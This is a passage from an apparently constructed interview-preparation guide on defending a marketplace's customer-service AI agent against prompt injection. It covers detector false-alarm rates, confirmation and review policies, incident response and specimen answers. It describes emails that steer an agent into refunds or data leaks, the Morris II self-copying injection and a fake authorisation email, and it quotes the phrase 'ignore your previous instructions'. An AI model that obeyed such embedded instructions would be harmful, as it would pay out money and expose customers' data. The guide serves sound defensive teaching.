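|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| After the second stage | about 86 | 100 | about 46% |

If an employee needs five minutes per flag, the first stage alone would produce about 425 hours of review a day, enough for 53 people. Adding the second stage cuts that to under 16 hours, or two people. But the second stage also misses nine or ten more attacks, so about 14 of the 100 get past both stages, and the refund limits have to contain them.

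The candidate should question these inputs too. Nobody knows the true number of attacks, and if there were only 10 a day, 0.2 percent of first-stage flags would be real. The 0.05 percent false alarm rate comes from a system that looks for questions about weapons. Customer email may be harder to sort because honest customers also give instructions, and a rate of 1 percent would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. The second stage must also make different mistakes from the first, because a near copy would repeat many of the same false alarms and remove far fewer than 98 percent of them.

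### When to block, ask or review

Suppose the system blocks every flagged request, and each wrongly blocked customer costs the company $5 in staff time. After the first stage there are about 53 false alarms for each real attack, so blocking saves money only if an average attack would cost more than about $263. The second stage reduces this to 1.2 false alarms per attack, which lowers the threshold to about $6.

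Some requests need no such calculation. The code should always refuse to pay an account that isn't on the order, since staff can handle the rare honest exceptions. If an email looks suspicious, the system can withhold the automatic refund and pass the message to an employee, so a false alarm delays the customer's request instead of rejecting it.

Asking for confirmation helps only if the person asked would want to stop the attack. When ChatGPT is about to send private information to a third party, OpenAI either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval. That works because the user is the likely victim. At the marketplace, the person emailing may be the attacker. Requiring confirmation in the customer's account can stop an impostor, but not a dishonest customer, who will approve the request.

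Reviewing small refunds afterwards is enough, because the company can absorb or recover the money. It can't take back a leaked address, so checks on personal data have to happen before the agent acts. The Australian guidance recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having the designers or operators, not the agent, decide which ones need human approval.

### Response to a break

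Suppose refunds jump one evening and the log shows hundreds of similar emails. The company should switch off automatic refunds but let the assistant keep drafting replies for staff. A single switch for the whole assistant would be simpler, but employees would hesitate to use it because every customer would lose service. The refund limit should trigger the pause automatically, because attacks can move quickly. In one campaign against Indian companies, CERT-In found that AI tools had cut the time between an attacker's entry and the final damage from days to a few hours.

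Staff then replace the assistant's login credentials, search the logs for other emails like the ones that worked, and identify the refunds and records involved. They rely on the system logs, not the assistant's account of what it did. If personal data leaked, the company has to tell the people affected and, in many countries, a regulator.

They also have to remove malicious instructions from stored records. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes Morris II, a demonstration in which an email containing such instructions entered an assistant's database and the assistant then copied them into new emails. Restoring the software alone would leave the attack in place.

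Finally, the company adds the attack and variations of it to its tests. OpenAI does more to protect its browser agent. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that OpenAI uses automated attackers to find new techniques, trains the agent against them, and uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring. A marketplace that buys its model from another company may not be able to retrain it, but it can change its own rules the same day.

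### Specimen answers to four short questions

These answers are constructed for this reference and don't come from real interviews.

"Is adversarial training a solution?" A weak answer is "Yes, you train the model on attacks until it stops falling for them." A stronger one would be:

> "Adversarial training is a partial defense. For image classifiers it has held up better than anything else, but the best CIFAR-10 network still gets about a quarter of images wrong under attack. With language models, developers train on the attacks they know about, and people find new ones. I'd use it to make successful attacks rarer, and then limit what the model can do when one works."

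An engineer should be able to explain how much protection the defense gives, what its limits are, and how to handle the remaining risks, without assuming that attackers will use only the attacks seen in training.

"This filter scored zero on a public benchmark. Do we ship it?" Here the score means that no attack succeeded. "No, benchmarks are meaningless" sounds tough-minded but is weak, because a bad score would have been a good reason to reject the filter. Compare:

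> "I wouldn't ship it on that evidence alone. How many attacks were there, and did anyone design them to beat this filter? A detector can stop every standard attack and still miss most attacks adapted to it. I'd run ours on live email for two weeks without letting it block anything, to see how many honest customers it flags, and have someone try to beat it during that time. If it does reasonably well, I'd ship it as an extra layer, provided the refund limits hold without it."

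This answer covers what evidence is missing and an easy way to get it, then ends with a decision. Engineers call the silent trial a shadow deployment.

"Why not just tell the model to ignore instructions in emails?" Many candidates would reply that an attacker can write "ignore your previous instructions". That is true, but it suggests that blocking the phrase would fix the problem. A better answer explains the cause:

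> "I would tell it that, because it takes almost no effort and stops some crude attacks. But my instruction and the email end up in the same text, and nothing forces the model to give mine priority. The model also can't ignore everything customers ask for. 'Please refund my broken kettle' is an instruction, and it's the reason the customer wrote. So I'd let the email affect what goes on the form, and let the code decide who gets paid."

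If the interviewer doubts that a careful model would be fooled, the candidate can mention an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It looked like a routine message about a company restructuring and said the assistant was authorised to process employee data. The attack worked in half the tests.

"Can this model be made impossible to jailbreak?" The weak answer, "No, every model can be jailbroken," is probably correct but gives the company nothing to act on. A strong candidate might say:

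> "Nobody knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak, and passing a test wouldn't prove we had done it. We can make jailbreaks take more time and effort to find, but the UK's AI Security Institute got past even Anthropic's classifiers after enough research. So I'd ask what someone could get by jailbreaking this product. I'd accept the risk of a rude poem, but a limit on refunds has to be enforced in the code."

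Yong and Joseph warn that the interviewer may then push back, perhaps by objecting that safeguards are pointless if someone will always get through. The candidate can defend the safeguards because the extra effort needed to bypass them still deters many attackers. If the interviewer points out that a published jailbreak takes the next attacker no effort, the candidate should concede that and add a plan for finding published jailbreaks and testing them against the product.
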